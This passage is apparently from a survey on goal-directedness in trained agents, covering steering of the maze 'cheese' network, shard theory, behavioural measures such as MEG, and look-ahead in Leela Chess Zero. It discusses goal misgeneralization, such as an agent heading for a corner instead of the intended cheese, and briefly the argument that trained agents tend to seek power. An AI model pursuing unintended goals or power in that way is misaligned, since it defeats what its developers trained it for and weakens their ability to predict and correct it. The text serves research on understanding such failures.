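To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for each open square. If the direct path to a square takes $t$ steps, and the network gives probability $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ to the correct move at step $i$, the score is

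$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a square just for being far away. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels by a smaller amount. Even the higher figure is far from full control. A mouse that moved correctly with probability 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without an error less than 3 percent of the time, though it could still arrive after some wrong turns.

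The farther a square was from the route between the mouse's start at the bottom left and the top right corner, the less often the edits got the mouse to go there. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes. When Mini and colleagues copied in activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

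### A goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues call what they found a goal representation. The argument for this name is that the rest of the network takes a location from these channels and works out moves toward it, even in mazes it has never encountered. The target is at least partly separate from the means of reaching it, a separation the tic-tac-toe table lacked. If changing one number sends an agent to a new place, and the agent finds its own way there, it is natural to say that the number was part of its goal.

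But one could also say that the edit changed a belief. If you convince someone looking for their keys that they left them in the kitchen, they will go there, but they still want their keys. Channel 55 normally indicates where the cheese is, so a large number in the wrong place may work like a false sighting of cheese. Changing "red" to "blue" in the lunar lander's rules was different, because it changed what kind of thing the lander went to.

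Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the belief reading. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it throughout a run cut the typical probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding it did almost nothing, though it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly if the vector represented how much the network "wants" cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place.

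They had more success changing the mouse's priorities with a vector for the top-right corner. They made this vector by comparing a maze with a version in which the open path reached farther into that corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, even though the vector doesn't correspond to any object the mouse could mistakenly see. Oddly, subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

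A game with several objects provides clearer evidence of a change of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis by a student at the University of Cape Town, who trained a smaller network to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels in the network responded to all the objects, at different strengths. The student then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and added a constant to all the activity in one layer. Without the edit, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. With 4.8 added, it took the green key first 94 percent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52 percent of the time, and no edit to that layer sent it to the gem more than about 3 percent of the time.

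This edit changes which object the agent pursues but not where the objects appear to be, so it is hard to describe as giving the agent a false belief about where things are. It could still give the agent a false belief about how far the game has progressed. Activity in this layer is strongly negative at the start and rises toward zero as the agent collects things, so adding a constant makes activity at the start resemble activity at a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. Adding 4.8 also pushes the network outside its normal range, as adding 5.5 does in the cheese maze, and the thesis warns that such edits may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses.

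The cross-shaped maze also had no locks, so the keys were useless and the agent could have gone straight to the gem. It went for the blue key instead. A policy can therefore keep pursuing a target when reaching it serves no purpose, even if someone can switch that target from outside.

### A bundle of impulses

Alex Turner, who supervised the cheese study, doubts that networks like this one contain a reward function that they maximize. His view, known as shard theory, is that training strengthens the computations that led to reward, in situations like those where they did so. This produces a collection of impulses, or "shards", that are each stronger in some contexts than in others. The mouse has one impulse toward cheese and another toward the top right corner, and the cheese impulse should be strongest near that corner, where it led to reward during training.

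The rival view, that the mouse has a single fixed goal, makes different predictions. A mouse that valued only cheese would always go for it. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 30 steps away was still worth 9.7 of its 10 points, and distance should hardly have mattered. A mouse that valued only the corner would take the cheese only when it was on the way. The actual mouse does neither. But it might value both, with fixed values $V_{\text{cheese}}$ and $V_{\text{corner}}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own. It would then choose the cheese at a fork when

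$$\gamma^{d_{\text{cheese}}}\,V_{\text{cheese}}>\gamma^{d_{\text{corner}}}\,V_{\text{corner}}$$

where each $d$ is a number of steps along the path. Straight-line distance doesn't appear in the formula. If two mazes have the same step counts, it makes no difference that the cheese is just behind a wall in one and far across the picture in the other. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking for exactly this difference, because an impulse triggered by what is nearby in the picture should respond to straight-line distance.

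Mini and colleagues predicted the mouse's choice from three measurements: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. As each measurement increased, the mouse became less likely to choose the cheese. The predictions based on all three were correct 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

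This supports Turner, but less strongly than it might seem. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks, including the main one, trained with corner regions of different sizes. This distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9 percent, and it had the expected effect in all 13 networks. But a fixed goal can explain that result too, for example if the mouse gets some value at every step from being near the corner and so gives up less by fetching cheese close to it. The effect of the straight-line distance best separates the two views, but it is the weakest of the three observations.

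Turner used the maze results to argue against *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), which assumes that training gives an agent a goal picked at random from all the reward functions that its training behavior would maximize. Turner pointed out that this set includes a function that matches the real reward in training and elsewhere rewards only the bottom left square. Most functions in the set would lead the mouse neither to cheese nor to the top right, so the mouse's actual behavior would be extremely unlikely under this assumption. Victoria Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't predict how a network will behave in new situations, but thought one could still predict that the network would tend to seek power, which is useful for most goals. She also asked what kind of mathematical object a shard is.

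Both sides have a point. The hypothesis that a reward function is drawn at random from all compatible ones is easy to beat, and a draw that favored simple functions would make "cheese" and "corner" much more likely. But a theory of impulses whose influence can vary with any context could explain almost any behavior after the fact, which is another form of the triviality problem. Turner replied that the predictions came before the results. Later work hasn't settled what a shard is. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a study of a maze-solving network, calls the mechanistic definition an open question and tests the narrower claim that cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around the cheese.

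Alternatively, the agent may have a mixture of impulses because it is weak. One of Turner's readers expected better agents to look more like maximizers, and offered even odds that a Dreamer-type agent, which learns a world model, would reach the cheese more than 90 percent of the time after the same training.

### Later tests with many agents

The basic failure doesn't depend on one program. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze in new code, with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and checked that policies that missed the cheese still headed competently for the corner.

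In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how consistent such agents are. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes it had never encountered, with 100 runs per pair.

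They asked whether one number per object could account for an agent's choices. In their model, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should pick A over B 73 percent of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should pick A over C 88 percent of the time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't fit the model. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object would win in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, although nothing in training had rewarded the agents for being consistent.

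This is better evidence of stable preferences than most people would expect from a set of separate impulses. But it doesn't contradict the cheese study, because each preference is an average over 100 mazes. An agent could favor whichever object looks closer in each maze and still have a consistent order of preference on average.

Some of their other findings also fit Turner's account well. The agents valued features that had accompanied reward, and kept valuing features of the first object after training had moved on to the second. If both objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and the second object's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the two training rounds could change the agents' final preferences considerably. None of this would happen if the agents' goal were only whatever the latest reward function specified.

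Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than color did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. No one could have predicted that choice from the training reward alone.

If Turner is right about the mouse, there may be no general answer to what it is trying to do. It heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, and editing one number can send it somewhere else.

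## Scoring a policy by how well a goal predicts its actions

The goal of reaching the cheese correctly predicts many of the maze mouse's moves, but not all of them. In the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, one can ask how much this goal helps to predict what the mouse does, rather than whether the mouse has it. Several groups of researchers have defined numerical scores for this. Computing them requires only a policy's behavior, so a network that runs no search can be scored as easily as a program that does.

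### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behavior. A device responds to its inputs according to some rule, while an agent takes the actions that best serve some goal. Suppose an observer records a system's inputs $x$ and actions $y$, and starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

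$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the same kind of average over devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and could make some proportion of wrong moves. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which gives 24 combinations and so $4^{24}$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$, fixed rules. The devices could also break their rules occasionally. The table gives the surprise of each path under each explanation, which is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, measured in nats. A lower number means a better explanation.

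| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation (a difference of 6.85 nats, or a factor of $e^{6.85}$). The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple reaction to walls would lead there.

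On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device explanation scores 28 nats higher if the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, but the agent explanation scores 34 nats higher if the observer assumes that they may occasionally switch. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

The result also depends on how the observer weights the explanations. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without its tree search. Describing the network as a device means listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But if devices include every possible program, with shorter ones given more weight, one of those programs is a general planner that takes a goal as input. The agent explanation's advantage can then never exceed the length of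 that planner's description. Penalizing slow programs creates the opposite problem if the penalty ignores the time agents spend planning, because nearly everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by counting the length of a goal's description twice. They call the resulting probability subjective and don't claim to have found an observer-independent answer.

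### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a device's predictions. To work out what behavior a goal predicts, they consider every level of competence, since an agent can have a goal and pursue it badly. For each level, they take the policy that achieves that much expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so the method is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

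For a single decision in situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

where $U$ is the utility function that stands for the goal. The number $\beta$ sets the level of competence. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. A negative $\beta$ favors the worst action. The score of a policy $\pi$ is then

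$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

The score measures how much better the goal predicts the policy's actions than random guessing among the $|A|$ available actions, using the level of competence at which the goal predicts them best.

Suppose a mouse in a corridor can go left or right, cheese lies on one side, and the mouse goes toward it 90 percent of the time. Let $U$ be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best predictor also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, which requires $\beta=\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The score is

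$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1-\ln 0.5\approx-0.325+0.693=0.368$$

| Chance of going toward the cheese | Best $\beta$ | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |

One can read the score as evidence. If the 90 percent mouse takes the cheese side in nine trials out of ten, the goal-based predictor gives that sequence a probability about 40 times higher than a coin flip would. In the last row of the table, a mouse that avoids cheese 90 percent of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it, because avoiding cheese so reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a policy a negative score.

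To find the best $\beta$, their algorithm compares how much utility the real policy earns with how much the predictor would earn, and raises $\beta$ if the predictor earns less. The 90 percent mouse earns $0.9-0.1=0.8$ on average. A predictor with $\beta=0$ earns 0, so $\beta$ rises until the predictor also earns 0.8, which happens at $\ln 3$. When a task has many steps, the algorithm works backward from the last one. It gives each action a value that includes what a similarly imperfect agent could expect to earn afterwards:

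$$Q_t(a,s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a',s')}\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $Q$ replaces the expected utility in the formula for $\pi_\beta$. If nobody knows what the goal might be, the algorithm can adjust a utility function along with $\beta$ to search for the goal that best predicts the policy's actions. The search may miss that goal, so the resulting score is a lower bound.

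MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it one square upward. An optimal policy scored 37.8 against the task's actual reward. A policy that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored only 2.4, and one that did so 50 percent of the time scored 0.2. The drop is probably so steep because the method predicts mistakes where they lose little reward, whereas these policies moved at random just as often at the edge of the cliff. With a utility function fitted to the behavior, the scores were 26.1 at 10 percent and 2.9 at 50 percent.

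A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. An optimal policy's score against the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, though the policy still did the task perfectly, because success is weaker evidence of aiming at a goal when more policies succeed. Its score with a fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its actions well. The goal that best predicts a policy can therefore be narrower than the one it was trained on.

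### The same score for a table and a planner

A two-row table can control the mouse in the corridor by sending it left if the cheese is on the left and right if the cheese is on the right. A planner can simulate both moves and choose the one that leads to the cheese. A network trained to copy the planner can choose the same moves in one forward pass. All three policies score 0.69 because the formula depends only on how probable each action is and what it brings about.

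People who share Dennett's view accept this result, and people who think that trying requires a certain mechanism reject it. Only the planner meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Ned Block, who denied that a lookup table that holds conversations is intelligent, would presumably also have denied that a table that finds cheese is trying to find it. A high score cannot settle this dispute, because the method doesn't measure how a policy produces its actions, but it can help people who care about mechanism decide which networks to examine. MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside networks could have advantages over measuring behavior if the techniques mature, and other researchers have since combined behavioral and internal tests of a language model.

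### How the choice of tests changes the score

A mouse that always goes right and ignores cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is on the right in every test. If the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, the mouse scores 0.37, the same as a mouse that follows the cheese 90 percent of the time. If the cheese is equally often on each side, it scores 0. In all three cases, it scores 0.69 for seeking the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent is a more complicated version of this mouse, because a test on its training levels would have supported "get the coin" about as much as "get to the far right".

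MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behavior only in the situations a policy meets. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. One remedy would be to score policies in deliberately altered environments as well, which they leave for later work. Their work builds on an earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and others that treats a system as an agent if it adapts when its environment starts to work differently. But that definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent in one diagram and not in another.

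The tester must also choose what the goal may be about. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the tester leave the policy's actions out of the goal and consider only their effects on the world. For a language model, this rules out goals about the text it writes, so the tester has to use a later effect, such as what a reader does next. If the tester doesn't measure what the policy is aiming at, its score may be misleadingly low.

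### Five expectations of a definition

Alignment researchers who write about goal-directedness tend to expect five things of a definition. It should limit what counts as a goal. A goal-directed system should be easier to explain by its goals than by its mechanism, cope with changed circumstances, pursue its goals efficiently even if it isn't very capable, and take the distant consequences of its actions into account.

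Both measures limit what counts as a goal, but only because the tester supplies the list of possible goals. The method of Orseau and colleagues compares how well a goal and a mechanical rule, or "device", predict the policy's actions, while MEG compares the goal only with chance. The difference matters for the mouse that always goes right. If the cheese is on the right in nine tests out of ten, "it wants cheese" beats a coin flip by 0.37 nats per decision, but the rule "go right" beats "it wants cheese" by another 0.33. A comparison with devices would reveal this after a few dozen tests, provided the devices included that rule. Coping with change doesn't improve a policy's score on either measure unless the tests include changes.

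The expectation about competence is the hardest to meet. MEG accounts for efficiency as it should, with scores in the table rising from 0.19 to 0.69 as the mouse gets more reliable. But intent alignment requires distinguishing trying from succeeding, which MEG cannot always do. A mouse that wants cheese but can neither see nor smell it scores 0, the same as a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. A mouse whose sense of smell is reversed always runs away from the cheese while expecting to find it. It gets the maximum score with a negative $\beta$, as if it were avoiding cheese. An observer who knew what the mouse believed would say it was trying to reach the cheese but was mistaken about the cheese's location.

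MEG doesn't favor distant goals either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if today's choice affects next week only through its effects on tomorrow, a policy scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. Testers can therefore use goals about tomorrow instead of waiting a week, but a high score doesn't show that a policy is pursuing a distant goal.

### A cheaper measure

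Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to reward looking ahead. Their measure asks how likely a policy $\pi_0$ is to come from solving for a randomly chosen reward function, compared with picking a policy at random:

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Nobody can check every reward function, so the researchers generate equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns a probability of $c=0.8$ to a policy having come from a reward function, then $G$ is 4. In another version, the reward functions are sparse, meaning that nearly all states give zero reward, so an agent has to look many steps ahead to do well.

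In 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating one state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed did this less and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a simple game of picking up and delivering a passenger, to compare policies that chose moves directly from a table of learned values with policies that used the same table to guide a tree search. They expected the searching policies to get higher ratings, but both kinds got roughly the same ratings. Someone who thinks trying requires search would call this a failure of the measure, while followers of Dennett could accept it as correct.

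The classifier did worse on another check, in which Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that it got trapped in loops. The policies' ratings hardly changed. They also hardly changed when every action was altered without affecting whether the policy stayed where it was. The classifier seems to have learned mainly how often a policy stays in place, which is related to pursuing rewards in these environments but is not the same thing.

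Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, taking the training signal from either one random word fragment per text or all of them. A classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which method they had used, even when they had fine-tuned the model on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method has a detectable effect on the model's internal activity, but not that the model pursues anything as a result. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no networks known for certain to be goal-directed on which to check their classifiers.

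### Whether the score describes the system

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that all such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system. They imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so its MEG score for seeking cheese is 0. But no behavior in that maze could score higher, and people can certainly try to find things that don't exist, so the score doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheese.

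In other examples, the goal itself is unclear. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and these goals imply different behavior if someone replaces the cheese with bread. The problem is harder with two mice. If the first sees the second walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which means reasoning about what the second is thinking about the first. The computation required for exact calculations of this kind grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

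Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because their language-model classifier read the network's activity, not its weights. Networks can store the same function in many different arrangements of weights and still have recognizable activity when they run, as the cheese channels in the maze network show.

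The main objection is stronger, but the people who devised the measures already accept much of it. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a score is the evidence a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to the reply that the measures are useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations.

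A score can depend on a model without being arbitrary. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the test route, but once everyone has agreed on the route, the figure is a fact about the car. Likewise, once a tester has fixed the situations and the candidate goals, the mouse's score of 0.37 is a fact about the mouse. But that score doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese, since the mouse that always goes right can get the same one.

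### What past behavior leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer could predict an agent's actions in a new environment under very favorable assumptions. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and that the observer knows its utility function. They also assume that the agent is right about what each of its decisions leads to in the training environment, and that the observer has seen the results of all those decisions.

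Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 percent of patients have the "1" value of blood pressure. In training, treatment 0 helps 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 helps 60 percent. The AI is then to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in training but disagree about these patients:

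| | Treatment 0 helps | Treatment 1 helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under world model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under world model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with world model A keeps choosing treatment 1, while an AI with world model B switches to treatment 0. No one could tell from their behavior in training which AI has which world model.

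The range of possibilities comes from simple arithmetic. The 40 percent of patients who had a blood pressure of 1 anyway are the only ones who show what the treatments do at that level. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 20 points out of 100. The other 60 percent could all favor either treatment once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 points or worse by as much as 40. In this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 only if

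$$P_1(z,\text{recovery})-P_0(z,\text{recovery})>1-P(z)$$

where $z$ is a blood pressure of 1 and the subscripts are the treatments. The known advantage has to exceed the share of patients about whom nothing is known. If 80 percent of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 helped all of them while treatment 0 helped a quarter, the advantage would be 60 points against an unknown 20, and the prediction would be safe.

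Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, then its past behavior rules out nothing. Watching the AI in several environments or knowing more about what causes what narrows the range of possibilities, while not knowing the AI's goal widens it. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90 percent of the time when a patient is well by that measure. The observer can then guarantee only that the AI considers treatment 1 no more than 64 points worse, instead of 40. If the two ideas of health needn't agree at all, the observer can't make any such guarantee.

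This makes it harder to test a proposed goal by predicting behavior in new situations. If the AI switches treatments when the observer expected it not to, the observer may have been right about its goal but wrong about its beliefs. A failed prediction is evidence against the AI having that goal only when the observer has good reason to think the AI understood the new situation.

The theorems concern predictions from records of past behavior. A developer who has the network can also run a copy of it in a simulation of the new situation and see what it does. This works for a lookup table as well as for a planner. To predict behavior in situations nobody thought to simulate, the developer would have to find out what the network represents and how it chooses actions.

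## A chess network that plays without a search program

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. With the search switched off, the network still plays strong chess, choosing each move in a single forward pass. Several groups of researchers have studied its internals to find out how. The network's two main outputs come from a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

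### Learning from a search's move counts

Leela's training games come from self-play, in which the engine plays both sides and searches before every move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this search works. It starts from the current position many times, and each time it follows a path of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet. At every position along the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

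$$q_a+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $p_a$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. $q_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The factor $c$ controls how much the search explores.

The search can come to favor a move that the policy head rated unlikely. Suppose $c$ is 2, and the policy head gives a quiet move a probability of 0.9 and a sacrifice 0.1. The search has tried the quiet move 96 times, with an average evaluation of 0.1, and the sacrifice 4 times, with an average evaluation of 0.6. The quiet move's total is $0.1+2\times0.9\times10/97$, or about 0.29, and the sacrifice's total is $0.6+2\times0.1\times10/5=1.0$, so the search tries the sacrifice next. As long as the evaluations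 stay the same, the next 600 tries all go to the sacrifice, which then has 86 percent of all tries.

Training adjusts the policy head to give each move a probability equal to its share of the tries. The loss for one position is

$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\ln p_a$$

which is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the shares exactly. The value head learns to predict the result of the game.

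Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, note that the version they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, which makes it a literal case of amortized optimization. The policy head's loss has no term for winning, and winning influenced its training only because the searches favored moves that led to wins.

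### How strong a player without search can be

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did something similar with a conventional chess engine as the teacher. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which at 50 milliseconds each would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

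They then trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, it runs once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is a search only in the sense that the model-free robot in the corridor searches, because no programmed step works out how the opponent might reply.

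In fast games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because virtually every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

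They also held a tournament among several programs and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, which are positions where one line of play clearly wins.

| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
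| AlphaZero with 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still makes a large difference. On the usual rating scale, a 566-point gap means Leela with search would score about 96 percent against its own policy head. The new network is also still rated 412 points below its teacher.

Some of the network's weaknesses come from its input and its training targets. Its input contains the current position but not the earlier moves, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also plays indecisively in won positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves required, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all these outputs to a 100 percent chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three but chose a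 move that left it with a forced mate in five. This would be harmless if it followed through, but it may switch to a different winning plan every turn and end up with a draw or even a loss. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network rated all of them above 99 percent.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. A 2-layer network solved 54.7 percent of a smaller set of puzzles, an 8-layer network solved 79.5 percent, and a 16-layer network solved 81.3 percent. Going to 32 layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that a deeper network might carry out more steps of something like a search, one layer after another, though extra layers could also help for other reasons.

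### Signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues looked for such steps inside Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is what the player does after the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes little sense unless the player considers the third move.

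The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, in order to find positions where look-ahead is likely. Their first experiment used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activity for one square at one layer with activity from the changed version.

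At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so this drop would turn 50 percent into 13 percent. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. The network was relying on information stored at a square that its piece would not reach until the following turn.

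A second experiment traced how this information affects the first move. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried it from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues set only that connection to zero, out of the head's $64\times64=4{,}096$. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

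Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads that match the moving piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles, which suggests that the heads help compute what the piece could do from there.

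Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move's destination from the network's activity. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, but in the other two experiments, interfering with this information changed the move.

### One line of play or several

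All these experiments follow the best line of play, which the researchers knew in advance. The experiments show that Leela uses information about where a good move leads, but not that it compares where several moves lead and picks the best. A network could recognize the knight sacrifice as promising from the arrangement of the pieces, check that mate on h4 follows, and never examine an alternative. That would be look-ahead without the search through possible outputs that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines. They also chose unusually difficult positions and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

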